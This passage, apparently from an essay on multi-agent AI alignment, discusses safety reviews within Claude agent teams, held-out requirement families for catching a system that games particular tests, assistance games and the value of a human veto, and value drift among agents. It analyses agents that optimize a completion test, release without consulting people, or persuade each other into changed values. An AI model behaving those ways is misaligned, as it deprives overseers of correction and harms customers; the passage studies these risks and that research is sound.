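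Srinivasan and colleagues' results support the point about authority. They tried reviews by separate reviewers, fellow programmers and the manager, each with ordinary instructions and with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system, but none reliably closed the gap. The most reliable remedy combined a document on the system's safety requirements with a safety lead, a programmer who was responsible for the whole system's safety and could change any file. Even this left Opus 4.6 about 8 points short in the news task. All the agents on each team used the same model, so the experiment shows that review by copies is weak but doesn't test a differently built reviewer.

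A reviewer can also work from requirements that the team has never seen. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) proposes replacing a single proxy with a large family of them. Each proxy has a measure of failure, a set of situations and a threshold for acceptable performance. For a self-driving car, one proxy might measure how closely the car imitates human drivers on ordinary roads, and another how often it collides in hazardous situations. Imitating people more closely than the first threshold requires cannot compensate for collisions.

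The developer trains the system on some of these requirements and tests it on others drawn independently from the same family. If it does much worse on the new ones, it has learned to satisfy particular tests rather than what they have in common. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua calculate how much testing this takes. Their simplest method estimates the difference in average squared violations to within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ. It uses

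*N* = 8 ln(4/δ)/ε²

new requirements, with 1/ε examples of each, and the same number of examples from the training requirements. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that means 3,506 new requirements and about 70,000 examples in total. A more elaborate method needs fewer examples, but even so, the release manager is unlikely to write thousands of requirements for one update. A company that releases software every week might accumulate them.

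The guarantee covers only the aspects of people's wishes that the family represents. If nobody thought of customers who press the button twice, the hidden requirements may omit them too. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that choosing requirements that faithfully capture people's intentions is an open problem. A different reviewer makes a bad proxy easier to catch, but somebody still has to find out what people want.

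### Learning the objective from people

Another approach is to leave the agent uncertain about the objective. In an assistance game, a person and an agent have the same reward, which depends on what the person wants. Only the person knows this at first. The agent assigns a probability to each of several possibilities and updates these probabilities as the person acts, answers questions or corrects it. LaCroix lists cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the standard version of this idea, among methods that use the difference in information between people and machines.

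The uncertainty gives the machine a reason to consult the person. Suppose the builder thinks there is a 60% chance that the manager would value a Friday release at +10 and a 40% chance that the manager would value it at −20, because of some consideration the builder does not know about. Holding the release is worth 0, and releasing without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. If the builder asks a manager who knows the answer, it will release only when the value is +10, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. Asking is still the best option if interrupting the manager lowers that value by 1.

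More generally, if *U* is the unknown value of an action and doing nothing is worth 0, then

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

The left side is what the agent expects if a well-informed person can stop the action, and the right side is what it expects if it decides alone. The agent never expects to do worse because the person has a veto, apart from the burden of using it. A builder that treated the completion test as the whole objective would not have this reason to ask the person.

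The argument holds only if the agent is uncertain about the right things. If the possibilities it considers do not include customers' dislike of double charges, no answer from the manager will lead it to that objective. An agent that is confident enough also has no incentive to ask. If the builder put the probability of +10 at 99%, releasing immediately would be worth 9.7 and asking would be worth 9.9 − 1 = 8.9, so it would release without asking even if its confidence was mistaken.

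The agent must also interpret people correctly. If the manager approves requests without reading them, an agent that takes each approval as an informed choice will learn the wrong objective. If developers learn an objective from people once and never update it, that objective is also a fixed proxy. Marklund and colleagues say their results apply to such objectives.

When there are several agents, evidence about what the person wants is spread among them. The manager may explain the deadline to the builder and complain about the last data leak to the reviewer, so each learns part of the objective. They should pool this evidence without counting it twice. Suppose all three agents read the same message, which is twice as likely if the manager wants a Friday release as if not. Starting from even odds, each should become 67% confident that the manager wants one. If each then treats the other two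 agents' conclusions as new evidence, the odds rise from 2 to 1 to 8 to 1, and its confidence rises to 89%, although the manager has said nothing more. The agents can avoid this by passing on the manager's message with its source instead of only their conclusions.

The agents also have to decide who asks the manager. Otherwise, each may leave the question to another so that nobody raises it, or all three may ask and waste the manager's time. A lead with explicit responsibility could collect the questions, much as the safety lead took responsibility for the combined system.

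With several people, the basic game no longer applies directly, because there is no single reward that everyone wants the agents to maximise. The agents can learn what each person wants but still have to decide how much weight to give each one. People may also have a reason to exaggerate, whereas a single person who exaggerated would only mislead an agent that was trying to help. Suppose an agent adds up the values that people report. If the product manager values the release at +10 and the head of security values it at −20, the total is −10 and the agent holds the release. The product manager could get the release by claiming a value of +30.

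### Alignment as a continuing and social process

People disagree and change their minds, so if agents keep learning from them, no single check can permanently establish that a team has the right goal. In *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025) argue that alignment should be a continuing process that accounts for how agents affect each other. They distinguish between alignment with the agents' common task, with the preferences of the people the agents serve, and with broader human values. Success in one kind of alignment can undermine another.

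Carichon and colleagues' main example is the aftermath of an earthquake. Agents for a charity, two governments and a logistics company share the goal of delivering medical aid effectively. But the charity wants aid to go where the need is greatest, the governments put their own citizens first, and the company wants to keep costs down. The agents could agree on efficient routes and still distribute the aid unfairly. Carichon and colleagues therefore want researchers to study cooperation between agents and alignment with people as one problem. They also call for tests of misalignment in groups, and for rules that make it possible to trace responsibility.

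The experiments with Claude teams provide some support for this view, since testing the model alone did not predict how the team would behave. But Carichon and colleagues take many of their predictions about groupthink, hierarchy and manipulation from research on people. They acknowledge that these mechanisms may not transfer to AI agents and should be treated as hypotheses. The improvement from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 also suggests that better training of individual models can sometimes remove much of the problem.

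A more fundamental objection is that, without a fixed standard, people may be unable to tell whether agents are learning better values or having their values corrupted. Carichon and colleagues argue that people and agents negotiate and shape values and preferences by interacting. If the release agents gradually persuaded each other that a few double charges were acceptable, their values would have changed in this way, but the manager would not want them to act on the new ones. Carichon and colleagues' definition of alignment includes human well-being and a plurality of people's values, which rules out some such results. But it does not specify who decides when those values conflict. They also recommend clear measures for choosing between the available compromises, but agents could start optimizing for the measures themselves.

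Continuous revision also takes people's time and makes it harder for agents to know which goal is current. The release team could limit both problems by making a few requirements permanent, such as keeping card numbers secret, and letting only the manager revise the rest. After the weekend, the manager could add a rule that one order must never lead to two charges. This would help the next release, but nobody thought of the rule until customers had lost money. To catch the next omission sooner, the manager could release each update to a few customers first and ask them whether anything went wrong, including those whose payments passed every test.
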